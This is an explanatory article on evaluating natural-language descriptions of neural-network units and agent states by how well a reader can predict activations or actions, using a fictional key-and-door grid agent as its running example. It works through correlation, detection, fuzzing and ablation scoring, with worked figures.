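# Scoring natural-language descriptions of an agent's internal states by what a reader can predict from them

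## Agents, internal states, descriptions and readers

A neural network that plays a game or steers a robot turns its sensor input into actions by computing long lists of numbers called activations. A researcher can ask a person or a language model to describe in plain English what those numbers represent. One way to test a description is to give it to a reader who has no access to the network, ask the reader to predict what the network will do next or how strongly some part of it will respond, and compare the predictions with what happened. This test comes from research on explaining classifiers and language models. It is more complicated to apply to agents because they act over time and carry information from earlier moments into later ones.

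### A small agent with a key to find

An agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose them. The running example is an agent that moves over a grid of tiles. A corridor runs from west to east, with one room on its north side, one on its south side and a locked door at its east end. In each episode, the key is in one of the two rooms. The agent can turn left, turn right, step forward, pick up the key or open the door, and it earns a reward for opening the door.

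The layout is fictional, but it borrows from two standard test environments, the Farama Foundation's *Key Corridor* and *Door Key*. In Key Corridor the agent has to explore to find a key in another room, and it sees only seven by seven tiles at a time. Three numbers per tile give the type of object, its colour and whether a door is open, closed or locked. The grid agent's observation at each step is 147 numbers in the same format.

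In one episode, the agent walks east past the doorway of the north room, and the key comes into view. The agent continues to the locked door, then returns west to a tile between the two doorways, where walls hide both rooms' interiors. The observation at that tile is the same whether the key was in the north room or the south room. If the agent still turns the correct way in episode after episode, its internal state must differ between the two cases.

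The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) puts the loop in two equations:

$$a_t = \pi(z_t), \qquad z_{t+1} = SU(z_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$$

The internal state $z_t$ is the vector of activations that the agent carries at time $t$ (many papers call it a latent). The policy $\pi$ maps $z_t$ to an action $a_t$, and the update rule $SU$ updates $z_t$ with the next observation $o_{t+1}$. Memory is anything in $z_t$ that depends on observations before the latest one. "The agent remembers the key" means that if the key had been in the south room, some entries of $z_t$ would differ at the junction, and the policy would output a left turn instead of a right one.

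An internal state can also contain information that the agent has computed from its current observation. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, with the whole board always in view. The agent's state has 32 numbers for each of 64 squares in each of three layers, or 6,144 numbers. The researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers with only 160 weights, to predict from the numbers for a square whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Probes on the agent's state did far better than probes on the raw board, and editing the plan inside the state changed the agent's later actions. The state therefore contained a plan that an observer would have had to work out from the board.

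Some agents also have a world model, a network that predicts what follows from an action. When the network runs on its own predictions, it produces an imagined rollout. For the grid agent, the rollout might be to move two steps north, see the key and pick it up, all before taking a real step. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2023) presents Dreamer, a well-known agent of this type. Dreamer's internal state combines a recurrent part, which carries information about the past, with a part that encodes the present input. The world model can predict the encoding from the recurrent part, so it can continue without new input. Dreamer evaluates these rollouts entirely in latent space (*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, 2026), so an imagined future is a series of vectors rather than words.

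Anyone describing a future that an agent predicts should check when the agent computes it. Dreamer uses rollouts to train its policy. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that a successor, Dreamer 4, used this approach to learn to obtain diamonds in the game Minecraft purely from recorded experience. Hafner and colleagues state that the 2023 Dreamer doesn't look ahead when it picks each action. MuZero, the usual example of an agent that plans, searches through its world model before it moves. "It foresees the door opening" can therefore be literally true of a MuZero-style agent at the moment of choice. For the same sentence to be true of a Dreamer-style agent, something else in its state would have to support it, such as a plan of the kind found in the Sokoban player.

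### Why asking the agent does not work

The grid agent takes 147 numbers as input and outputs one of five actions, so it can't receive a question or give an answer. A researcher can train a second network to describe the agent's state in sentences. This second network is an explainer, the general term for the person or model that writes the description, and it can be wrong about the agent just as an outside observer can.

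Some robot policies produce words as well as movements, but the internal directions that control the words may not control the movements. In *Says Left, Reaches Right*, Palnitkar and Kurdydyk (2026) examined one such policy, G0.5, which writes a short plan, such as reaching for a handle with the right gripper, and then generates the movement from the same network. Editing the internal directions tied to the words "left" and "right" switched the side in 88% of the plans that named one. It redirected none of the 35 reaches to the other arm, although it stalled some of them. Changing the instruction redirected 29%. When they forced the plan's wording to the other side and transplanted the network's recurrent memory from a run with the opposite instruction, 60% were redirected, so the arm depended mostly on a part of the state that the word edits did not control.

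The result comes from one model, and the researchers decoded its movements offline instead of running them on a robot. They tested whether edited words control the arm, but not whether unedited words predict its movements. Even so, the result is a good reason to test an agent's own sentences the same way as anyone else's descriptions of it, instead of assuming they report what causes its actions.

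### Units and moments

Descriptions of an agent can be about two different things. One is a unit, which is a single neuron, channel or learned feature direction whose activation a researcher can record over many inputs. "Active when a key is visible" describes a unit of the grid agent, and it applies to every input the agent might receive. *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports examples from an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. One neuron responds when both legs touch the ground, another when the craft is high up or moving fast, and a third when it is low and to the left. The second neuron shows that a unit need not match a single human concept.

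*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), which studies language models, treats such a description as a claim that the unit is active on all the inputs that fit the concept and on no others. "Active when a key is visible" would then be wrong if the unit were inactive when a key is visible, or active when only a yellow door is.

The other object is one internal state at one moment. "Heading back for the key in the north room" describes the vector $z_t$ at the junction, and it may be false three steps later. Descriptions of this type earn their keep where the same visible situation can lead to different actions. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) has a neat example from a simulated search-and-rescue task. An engineer agent stands at a given square and is about to go east. What it does after that depends on whether it is exploring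 rooms or clearing rubble, and the square and the eastward step fit both. (The explanations in that work come from a decision tree that approximates the policy, so they describe behaviour and not activations.)

The split between unit and state descriptions roughly follows the distinction Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) draw in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* between global interpretability, which concerns general patterns, and local interpretability, which concerns the reasons for one decision. A researcher can test one unit description on thousands of inputs, but a state description comes with only one next action. Whether a reader predicts that action correctly is weak evidence of the description's quality. Scores for state descriptions are therefore nearly always averages over many descriptions, so they measure the explainer more than any single description.

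### What the reader receives and what counts as a hit

The reader is the person or model that predicts from the description. Papers also use the names simulator, explainee and solving player. A reader who works from "only the description" has no access to the agent, including its activations and weights, and cannot run its policy, but may still see other information.

A reader given a unit description also sees each test input, because a description such as "active when a key is visible" can only be used to predict activation for a particular view. The reader looks at the grid view, or a text version if the reader is a language model, and estimates the unit's activation.

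A researcher can give the reader a state description with or without the agent's observation. A reader given only "heading back for the key in the north room" does not know which way the agent faces or how far it has come, and so can hardly choose between a right turn and a step forward. If the reader also sees that the agent faces west with a doorway on its right, the right turn becomes the obvious answer. But a reader who sees the observation could have narrowed the options to two without any description. The two versions of the test measure different things, so a score means little unless the researcher reports which one was used.

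The score itself has three steps: predict, compare, average. For test items $i = 1, \dots, N$, with description $d_i$, whatever else the reader sees $x_i$, and the agent's true action or activation $y_i$,

$$\hat{y}_i = R(d_i, x_i), \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m(\hat{y}_i, y_i)$$

where $R$ is the reader and $m$ measures agreement. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, use the simplest version, in which $m$ is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise, and their $R$ can be a human or a trained language model. The result is the simulation score. For graded activations a measure over the whole test set, such as a correlation, usually replaces the count of hits.

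If five of ten grid views include a key, a reader given the description "active when a key is visible" predicts that the unit will be active in those five and silent in the rest. The unit is actually active in four of the five and silent in the other six views, including one where the key is at the far edge. The reader is right on nine of the ten views, for a score of 0.9, and the one miss suggests that a better description would mention distance. The same method works for actions. If a reader gets a fresh state description at each of twenty moments and correctly names the agent's next action in thirteen of them, the score is 13/20, or 0.65. Judging either score as good or bad requires measuring how well the same reader does without the description.

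The target $y_i$ is what the agent did, whether or not it was the right action. Doshi-Velez and Kim make this explicit in their definition of forward simulation, the task of predicting a model's output from an input and an explanation. If the grid agent walks past the key it needs, a reader who predicted "pick up" is wrong.

Accuracy in predicting one action or activation captures only a small part of what a reader has learned. An older proposal, *Translating Neuralese* (2017), compares whole beliefs. It studies agents that send each other vectors as messages, and treats a message's meaning as the probabilities a listener assigns to the sender's possible situations after receiving it. A phrase is a good translation to the extent that it leads to the same probabilities across the contexts in which the message occurs. This criterion is more demanding than the simulation score, and it requires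 a model of how the listener updates its beliefs.

### True, useful and convincing

The score relies on the assumption that a description should improve prediction if it is both true and informative. "The agent is in a building" is true of the grid agent at every step, but it is too uninformative to help anyone predict what the agent will do. The reader must also be competent enough to draw the right conclusions, since one who confuses left and right won't benefit from even an excellent description.

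The assumption is that a true description helps a reader predict the agent, but anyone who judges a description by its score is inferring truth from successful prediction. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) state what this inference requires, which they call the model assumption. It holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, if a reader relies on a description and reaches different decisions from the agent's, that is evidence against the description. The other half of the assumption, that matching decisions imply matching reasoning, is much harder to believe.

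Suppose a second grid agent has no memory of the key. It has learned to take the first doorway on its right after coming back from a locked door. An explainer writes "heading back for the key in the north room". This description is false, but it leads the reader to predict the correct turn whenever the key is in the north room. Only episodes with the key in the south room show the error, because the agent still turns right.

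A description is faithful if it accurately describes what the agent's internals represent or do, and plausible if it convinces a reader. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgements of quality measure plausibility and should not be used to test faithfulness, because people who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model. Scoring explanations by their similarity to human-written ones has the same defect. Hase and colleagues point out that when a model gives the wrong answer, an explanation that supports the right answer will resemble the human text more closely, and so score higher, than one that supports the model's answer.

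A prediction test improves on both because the agent's behaviour shows whether the reader's predictions were right, but it still measures faithfulness only indirectly. The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats every current measure of faithfulness as a proxy with its own assumptions, and notes that conclusions can change with the task and the model. For the second grid agent, whether the proxy works depends on which episodes are chosen.

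### From human forecasters to language models

Doshi-Velez and Kim count a 2009 test by Chang and colleagues, in which people had to spot the intruder in a topic model's output, as an early form of forward simulation. Later experiments with human predictors include *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) and *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020), which used an agent that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. Also in 2020, Hase and colleagues replaced the human reader with a language model. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) applied the approach to language models' explanations of their own answers, and OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) applied it to single neurons. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) continues this work. Language-model readers are now common enough that *Limitations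 of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) is devoted to how they go wrong.

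## Scoring a description of a unit by predicting its activations

Most tests of unit descriptions derive from a method that OpenAI published in May 2023, cited as Bills et al. OpenAI used GPT-4 to write and score a description of every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller language model. Few people would now run the method exactly as published, but newer versions keep most of its four steps: record, describe, predict and correlate. The same steps can be applied to an agent's units.

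### The 2023 method

GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, or 307,200 in total, and each neuron has one activation per token (a word or part of a word). Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) report in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* that OpenAI ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts through the network and, for each neuron, picked the five with the highest single activations. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in a set of class notes titled *Automated Interpretability*, give the figures as 50,000 excerpts and the top 20, so anyone replicating the work should take the settings from OpenAI's released code.

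GPT-4 then wrote the description from the top excerpts, which it received as two columns, with each token next to its activation. The researchers had rescaled the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10, setting negative values to 0 and the neuron's maximum to 10. The description was a short phrase, like "active when a key is visible" for the grid agent.

In the third step, GPT-4 was also the reader. Its prompt began with an explanation of the 0 to 10 scale, a note that most activations are 0, and a few solved examples from other neurons. The rest of the prompt was the description and an excerpt that the explainer had not seen, with "unknown" in place of each activation. The reader predicted the unknown activations, and the score was the correlation between its predictions and the neuron's true activations.

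### From token probabilities to a prediction

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and OpenAI's method uses those probabilities instead of a single written answer. At each "unknown", the code looks up the 15 most probable tokens, keeps the whole numbers from 0 to 10 and discards the rest. It then rescales the remaining probabilities $p_k$ to add up to one and takes the expected value:

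$$\hat{y} = \frac{\sum_{k=0}^{10} k\, p_k}{\sum_{k=0}^{10} p_k}$$

Suppose the reader gives probability 0.45 to "7", 0.27 to "8", 0.09 to "6" and 0.09 to "0", and the last 0.10 goes to tokens that aren't numbers. Dividing the four number probabilities by their sum, 0.90, gives 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The prediction is the expected value, 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 6 + 0.1 × 0 = 6.5, which reflects the reader's uncertainty. If the reader instead gives equal probability to 0 and 8, the prediction is 4, which has a smaller error than a confident 8 when the true value is 0.

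The word "unknown" fills every blank in advance, so one pass through the model yields predictions for all 64 tokens, and no prediction depends on an earlier one. This works only if the researcher can see the model's probabilities for tokens inside the prompt. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the providers of leading closed models did not expose these probabilities. Without them, the researcher can use a separate prompt for each token, which is slow, or ask the reader to write whole numbers, which loses information about the reader's uncertainty.

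### The correlation, worked on six frames

The Pearson correlation between true activations $y_i$ and predictions $\hat{y}_i$ over $n$ test items is

$$r = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\bar{y})(\hat{y}_i-\bar{\hat{y}})}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\bar{y})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{y}_i-\bar{\hat{y}})^2}}$$

where the bars mark averages. It is 1 when the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the truth, 0 when there is no linear relationship and −1 when they move in exactly opposite directions.

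A reader with the description "active when a key is visible" looks at six frames from the grid agent:

| Frame | View | True activation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty corridor | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Closed door | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Key two tiles ahead | 8 | 7 |
| 4 | Key three tiles ahead | 6 | 7 |
| 5 | Key at the far edge | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | Bare wall | 1 | 0 |

The true activations average 2.5 and the predictions 3.33. Multiplying each frame's two deviations from these averages and adding up the products gives 48.0. The squared deviations add up to 63.5 for the true activations and 57.3 for the predictions, so

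$$r = \frac{48.0}{\sqrt{63.5 \times 57.3}} \approx 0.80$$

Nearly all of the loss comes from frame 5. If the reader had predicted 0 there, $r$ would have been 0.97.

Halving every prediction and adding 1 gives 1, 1.5, 4.5, 4.5, 3.5 and 1. The top of the fraction halves to 24.0. The sum of the predictions' squared deviations falls to a quarter, 14.3, so its square root also halves and $r$ is still 0.80. Multiplying the predictions by any positive factor and adding any constant leaves the correlation unchanged. This is convenient because the 0 to 10 scale is arbitrary and the reader can't know what a 10 means for a given unit. But it also hides some errors. A reader that predicts 5 for every silent frame and 10 for every active one can score a perfect 1 on a unit that is either on or off, even though it never predicts 0.

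The formula is undefined when either column is constant, because it then divides by zero. This happens when a vague description leads the reader to predict 0 everywhere, or when the unit never fires in the test frames. A researcher should score a constant prediction as 0 but count a unit that never fired separately, as untested.

### What the scores were

OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8, or about one in 300. The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, and OpenAI considered most of the well-explained neurons uninteresting. The six-frame example also scores about 0.8, even though one of its six predictions is a serious false alarm, so a description can score this high and still be partly wrong.

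Scores were lower in deeper layers and in larger networks. Atkinson and Feucht report an average of 0.147 in layer 10. Lee and colleagues re-ran the pipeline with a cheaper reader, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, and GPT-4's descriptions of 480 randomly chosen neurons averaged 0.12. The average was only 0.23 for neurons whose published scores were above 0.35, an early sign that these scores do not carry over well between set-ups.

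Scores are low partly because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity, and no short phrase covers them all. OpenAI also searched for better units, in the form of directions that combine many neurons. The procedure started from a random direction, had GPT-4 describe it, and then adjusted the direction so that its activations matched the reader's predictions more closely. After repeated rounds in layer 10, the average score rose to 0.718, measured on a mix of strongly activating and random excerpts, which is an easier test than random text alone. Because the procedure also fits the unit to the description, the result shows that describable directions exist but is little evidence of what the network's own neurons do.

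The researchers worried that GPT-4 as explainer might pass information to GPT-4 as reader in wording that means something only to GPT-4. To check, they asked people to compare descriptions, and Atkinson and Feucht report that people preferred the ones that scored well. This is decent evidence against a private code, but weaker evidence that the descriptions are faithful and not just plausible. Using different models for the two roles is a simple extra precaution.

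OpenAI's own caveats still hold. The descriptions cover only which text activates a neuron, not what the neuron does to the network's output. A neuron that fires on full stops could help the network predict a capital letter or count sentences. The descriptions also report a correlation on a particular kind of text, so even a high-scoring one could fail badly on another kind.

### What has changed since

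Lee and colleagues replaced the two columns of tokens and numbers in the explainer's prompt with the plain excerpt, followed by a list of the tokens that activated the neuron most. The new prompt was less than half as long. It raised the average score on random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125 with GPT-3.5 as the explainer, but made no significant difference with GPT-4.

A bigger change was in which units researchers describe. Many now describe the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a very large set. (Papers call these features "latents", which is confusing because the word is also used for an agent's whole internal state.) Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions of these features score significantly higher than descriptions of neurons.

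*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) still scores descriptions by correlation, but gives each neuron several descriptions instead of one. It splits a first draft into separate conditions, groups them by meaning and writes a description for each group. It then rewrites each description several times, guided by its score. In layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, this produced about five descriptions per neuron, and the rewriting raised the average score from 0.45 to 0.51. These scores are not comparable with OpenAI's, because each description has to account only for its own share of the neuron's activating text. Anyone who uses scores to guide rewriting also needs to test the final descriptions on items not used in the rewriting.

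### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues treat the description as a classifier that should separate activating inputs from the rest. They argue that predicting exact activation strength is the wrong task for sparse features. A typical feature is active in less than 0.01% of contexts, so most of its variation lies in whether it is active at all.

In detection, the reader sees whole inputs and decides whether each one activates the unit. Given the description "active when a key is visible" and five views from the grid agent, a reader might answer 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, where 1 means active. In July 2024, EleutherAI, the research group that developed the method, described a way to choose the inputs. An evaluator sorts the activating examples by strength, divides them into ten equal groups, takes five from each, and adds 20 random examples that don't activate the unit. The score is the average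 of the share of active examples that the reader labels active and the share of inactive ones that it labels inactive, so a reader that labels everything active scores 0.5. If the reader correctly labels 45 of the 50 active views and 16 of the 20 inactive ones, the score is (0.90 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.85.

In fuzzing, the researcher marks some tokens in each excerpt, and the reader decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the unit. EleutherAI's recipe takes seven activating excerpts from each of the ten strength groups and marks the activating tokens in five of them and random non-activating tokens in the other two. For a grid agent with a separate activation for each tile, the researcher can outline tiles instead. The reader then sees a view that activates the unit and decides whether the unit is active on the outlined tiles.

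Running both fuzzing and detection helps show what is wrong with a description. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" identifies the right token but ignores the context, so it can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, which includes sentences that contain "stop" but don't activate the feature. Such a description can still score well on OpenAI's simulation test, because a reader that predicts high activation for every "stop" can still reach a high correlation.

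Paulo and colleagues compared the methods by the size of the prompts needed to test one unit on 100 excerpts, and by agreement with people who rated how well 81 descriptions fitted the activating text:

| Method | Reader's task | Input tokens per unit | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict a strength for each token | 104,900 in one pass, 496,900 token by token | 0.60 |
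| Detection | Does this input activate the unit? | 17,000 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Are the marked tokens the right ones? | 19,600 | 0.69 |
| Embedding | Match the description to inputs by vector similarity | 4,000 | 0.32 |

Fuzzing comes out best, but EleutherAI found a serious weakness in it. Their reader, Llama 3 70B, did well on correctly marked excerpts but missed nearly all the wrongly marked ones, even though the wrong tokens were random. A reader that accepts nearly everything can therefore get a good fuzzing score, so it makes sense to report accuracy on correctly and wrongly marked excerpts separately. EleutherAI also suggests harder counterexamples, such as replacing the activating word with a synonym that does not activate the unit. In the grid world, that could mean replacing the key with a ball of the same colour.

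The savings matter much more to someone describing millions of features than to someone studying a small agent. The Sokoban agent has only 96 channels, and scoring that many units on text by the slowest form of simulation would cost about $18 at the 2024 prices that Paulo and colleagues used for Llama 70B. Rendered frames may need longer prompts. The choice of method for an agent can depend on how its units behave. Detection suits a feature that is nearly always inactive. Correlation is better for a recurrent unit that takes some intermediate value at every step, because such a unit has no natural boundary between active and inactive.

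A low score can mean either that the description is bad or that the unit has no describable pattern. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) offers a test that needs no description. The evaluator sees four inputs that activate a unit and one that does not, and has to find the odd one out. People succeeded 64% of the time over 105 features, where guessing would give 20%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same features had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores. If an evaluator can find the odd one out but the description scores badly, the explainer has probably missed a pattern.

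### Asking the reader to build the test

A researcher can also reverse the test by asking the reader to write inputs that should activate the unit and then running the network on them. Atkinson and Feucht describe two systems that work this way. SASC, a method for units that respond to text, has a language model write passages that fit the description. It then measures how many standard deviations the unit's average activation on those passages is above its average on unrelated text. MAIA does something similar for image neurons by writing prompts for an image generator.

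This method suits agents that live in a simulator, where the researcher can place a key on any tile without needing an image generator. The reader for "active when a key is visible" could lay out ten grids with a key and ten without. EleutherAI points out the method's main weakness: a reader who knows only the broad description of the "stop" feature might write only sentences with "don't" and never test "won't". With an agent, the reader might also build positions the agent would never reach, where its units may behave in ways irrelevant to normal play.

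### Neurons in image networks

An agent's units usually respond to pictures or grids, so experiments on image classifiers are a closer model for them than experiments on text. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) first tested how much a neuron's strongest activations matter. They switched off the channels of ResNet-50, an image classifier, one at a time and measured how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 images. MILAN, an earlier description method, had used only the 15 images that activated a channel most. On average, those images accounted for 0.26% of a channel's total impact, and the top tenth of all images accounted for 31%. One channel responded most strongly to snow and skiing and less strongly to dog-like animals, so a description written from its top images would leave out the dogs.

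Their alternative is a weighted list of concepts. The predicted activation for an image $x$ is

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\, P(c_i \mid x)$$

where $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that concept $c_i$ is present and $w_i$ is its weight. For the snow channel, the list begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. A list for a grid agent's unit might be 8 × "key within three tiles" + 2 × "locked door in view". It predicts 8 for a nearby key, 2 for a door alone and 10 for both. A reader who gets the same facts as a sentence has to guess the proportions.

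The reader in these experiments was SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a phrase matches an image. Oikarinen and Weng calibrated it on labelled photographs so that its outputs behaved like probabilities. SigLIP has to process each image only once, no matter how many descriptions there are, so they could test every ResNet-50 neuron on 10,000 images. They report that OpenAI had used five to ten excerpts per neuron.

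The weighted lists reached an average correlation of 0.38 on ResNet-50, compared with 0.09 to 0.19 for three earlier methods. Across five networks, the lists' averages ranged from 0.22 to 0.50. Some of the lead presumably comes from the format, because the earlier methods gave one concept per neuron and the lists could have up to ten. The reader and the model that supplied the concept probabilities for writing the lists were both SigLIP models, which might have favoured the lists. But the lead persisted when Oikarinen and Weng used a reader from a different family.

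### Putting the predictions back into the network

All of these scores measure whether the reader can tell when a unit is active. Ablation scoring tests whether the reader's predictions could do the unit's job. The researcher runs the network, overwrites the unit's activation with the prediction and measures how much the output changes. Atkinson and Feucht give OpenAI's formula:

$$A = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x, n{=}s(x)),\; m(x)\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x, n{=}\mu),\; m(x)\big)\right]}$$

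Here $m(x)$ is the network's normal output on input $x$, a list of probabilities. The prediction $s(x)$ replaces the activation of unit $n$ in the top line, and the unit's average activation $\mu$ replaces it in the bottom line. JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two lists of probabilities that is 0 when they are identical. The grid agent's output is the probabilities of its five actions. If the average JSD is 0.03 with the predicted activations and 0.10 with the constant average, the score is 1 − 0.03/0.10 = 0.70. A perfect prediction scores 1, a prediction as good as the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

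The scale of the predictions now matters. Halving them and adding 1 left the correlation unchanged, but the network would receive 4.5 where the unit's real value was 8. The researcher first has to convert the predictions to the unit's scale, using $c \cdot s(x) + d$. On the six frames, the best straight-line fit multiplies by 0.84 and subtracts 0.29, so a prediction of 7 becomes 5.6. OpenAI calculated $c$ and $d$ from the correlation. Oikarinen and Weng searched for the pair that gave the best ablation score on a separate set of images, which took more computation and produced noticeably higher scores.

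Even so, the ablation scores were very low. On the same ResNet-50 neurons, the weighted lists had an average correlation of 0.38 but an average ablation score of 0.07, and the earlier methods had ablation scores of about 0.02 at most. This version of the ablation score used changes in the classifier's loss instead of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Correlation and ablation scores rose together along a curve, so correlation does help to rank descriptions, which is why OpenAI mostly relied on it as the measure that takes less compute. But it is far too optimistic to read a correlation of 0.38 as "we understand about a third of what this neuron does". *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* similarly found that OpenAI's descriptions, even those given the highest confidence, had little or no causal effect.

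The ratio also becomes unreliable when a unit barely affects the output, because the denominator is then close to zero. Reporting the denominator alongside the score makes such units easy to spot.

Some units are easier to describe by their effects than by their inputs. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature that makes a language model produce words about reputation, although the text that activates it follows no simple pattern. Their intervention scoring has the subject model generate text with and without a boost to the feature. A description scores well if the reader finds it more probable after the boosted text than after the normal text. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test. An agent may well have units that are easier to describe by their effects, for example one that favours turning back. The equivalent test would show the reader trajectories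 produced with and without the boost. Very strong boosts make almost any feature look interpretable, so comparisons are fair only at equal boost strength.

### Moving the test to an agent

Applying these methods to a game player or a robot means extrapolating from text and still images. The researcher first has to decide what replaces the token as the test item. For units with one activation per frame, it is the frame. Other units, such as the channels in the Sokoban agent, have one activation per square. For these, the researcher can ask for a prediction for each square or reduce each frame to one number by taking the mean or maximum. Reducing is simpler but discards location, so the score no longer tests most of the content of a description like "marks the square where the agent will push a box".

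The 0 to 10 scale may also need to change. OpenAI's version sets negative activations to 0, but many recurrent units take both positive and negative values, and the negative values may have their own meaning. For example, a unit might be positive when the key is in the north room and negative when it is in the south room. A scale from −10 to 10 would preserve that distinction.

The frame then has to be presented in a form the reader can use. In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) wanted GPT-4o to explain neurons that respond to image patches in LLaVA, a model that takes images and text. Giving GPT-4o numerical codes for the patches failed because it could not learn what the codes meant from a few examples. Fading each patch of the image according to its activation worked. GPT-4o described one neuron as responding to indoor settings when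 it saw five unaltered pictures of rooms, but correctly answered "lamps" when it could see which patches were active.

GPT-4o couldn't act as the reader for images because it couldn't place its predictions on the correct patches. Xu and colleagues instead used a segmentation model, which outlines whatever a phrase names, and counted patches inside the outline as 1 and all others as 0. The average correlation was 0.16 for neurons that respond to images and 0.24 for neurons that respond to text. Some of that gap may come from the cruder image reader, which can't express "weakly active", rather than from worse descriptions. GPT-4o is an old model by now, so its failure is mainly a reason to check any reader before trusting its scores. A simple check is to ask the reader questions with known answers about the rendered frames, such as whether a key is visible and how many tiles away it is.

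A grid agent's observations are easier to put into text than photographs, because the simulator records what is on every tile. The researcher can write "key, two tiles ahead, one to the left" instead of sending a picture. The text limits how well a description can score, though. If it leaves out whether a door is locked, "active near locked doors" will score poorly even if it is exactly right. The simulator can also supply the concept probabilities for a weighted list, as ones and zeros, without a model like SigLIP.

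Memory is the hardest part of carrying this method over from image classifiers to recurrent agents. A classifier neuron's activation depends only on the current image, which the reader also sees, but a recurrent unit's activation depends on everything since the episode began. For example, suppose a unit stores where the key was, and the reader is given four identical frames from the junction between the two rooms. Two come from episodes with the key in the north, where the unit's activation is 8, and two from episodes with the key in the south, where it is 0. A reader who sees only these frames must predict the same activation for all four, so even a perfect description scores 0. If the reader also sees the earlier frames, they can predict all four activations correctly, and the description scores 1.

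Language-model tests have a milder form of this problem. Paulo and colleagues showed their explainer excerpts of 32 tokens and expected to miss features that depend on longer stretches of text. For an agent, a researcher can check whether the reader's window is long enough by resetting the agent's memory, replaying only the frames in the window and comparing the unit's final activation with the recorded one. If they differ, the unit depends on something the reader can't see. The rendering should also include the step number. EleutherAI found a small number of language-model features that respond to position in the text, and an agent's unit could similarly track the time since the episode began.

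Ablation scoring needs similar care because overwriting a recurrent unit at one step also changes later states. The key-memory unit may not affect the agent's actions for twenty steps and then determine which way the agent turns at the junction. A researcher who overwrites the unit for a single step and checks only the next action will usually conclude that it does nothing. To detect the effect at the turn, the researcher can overwrite the unit at every step while replaying the recorded observations, so that both runs receive the same frames.

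## Scoring a description of a state by predicting the agent's next action

The reader sees a description of the agent's state, such as "heading back for the key in the north room", and predicts what the agent will do next. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) proposes this task as one of its tests for explanations of agents.

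### Running the test

1. Run the agent and sample moments from its episodes. At each one, save the observation, the internal state $z_t$ and the probability that the policy gives to every action.
2. Give the explainer $z_t$ and ask for a description. The explainer must not see the action or anything that happens after it.
3. Fix what the reader sees besides the description, and keep it the same for every item. The main choice is whether to include the observation. The reader also needs the list of actions and the rules of the environment.
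4. Ask the reader for the next action, or for a probability for each action.
5. Compare the answers with what the agent did.

Saving the policy's probabilities matters because many policies choose partly at random. If the policy turns left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4, even a reader who knows the policy perfectly can predict its action correctly at most 60% of the time. A researcher who saved only the chosen action would blame the descriptions for the 40% of predictions that were wrong.

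*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025) has a prompt for model readers that is simple enough to copy. It contains a driving scenario and an explanation, and asks for one vehicle's final goal and next manoeuvre, each from a list of four. The model has to answer with the number of an option, which is easy to check automatically. If the researcher can see the model's token probabilities, rescaling them over the option numbers gives a probability for each action, much as OpenAI did for activations. Otherwise the researcher can ask for percentages, or ask the same question twenty times and count the answers. Shuffling the options between items also helps, in case the reader tends to pick the first one.

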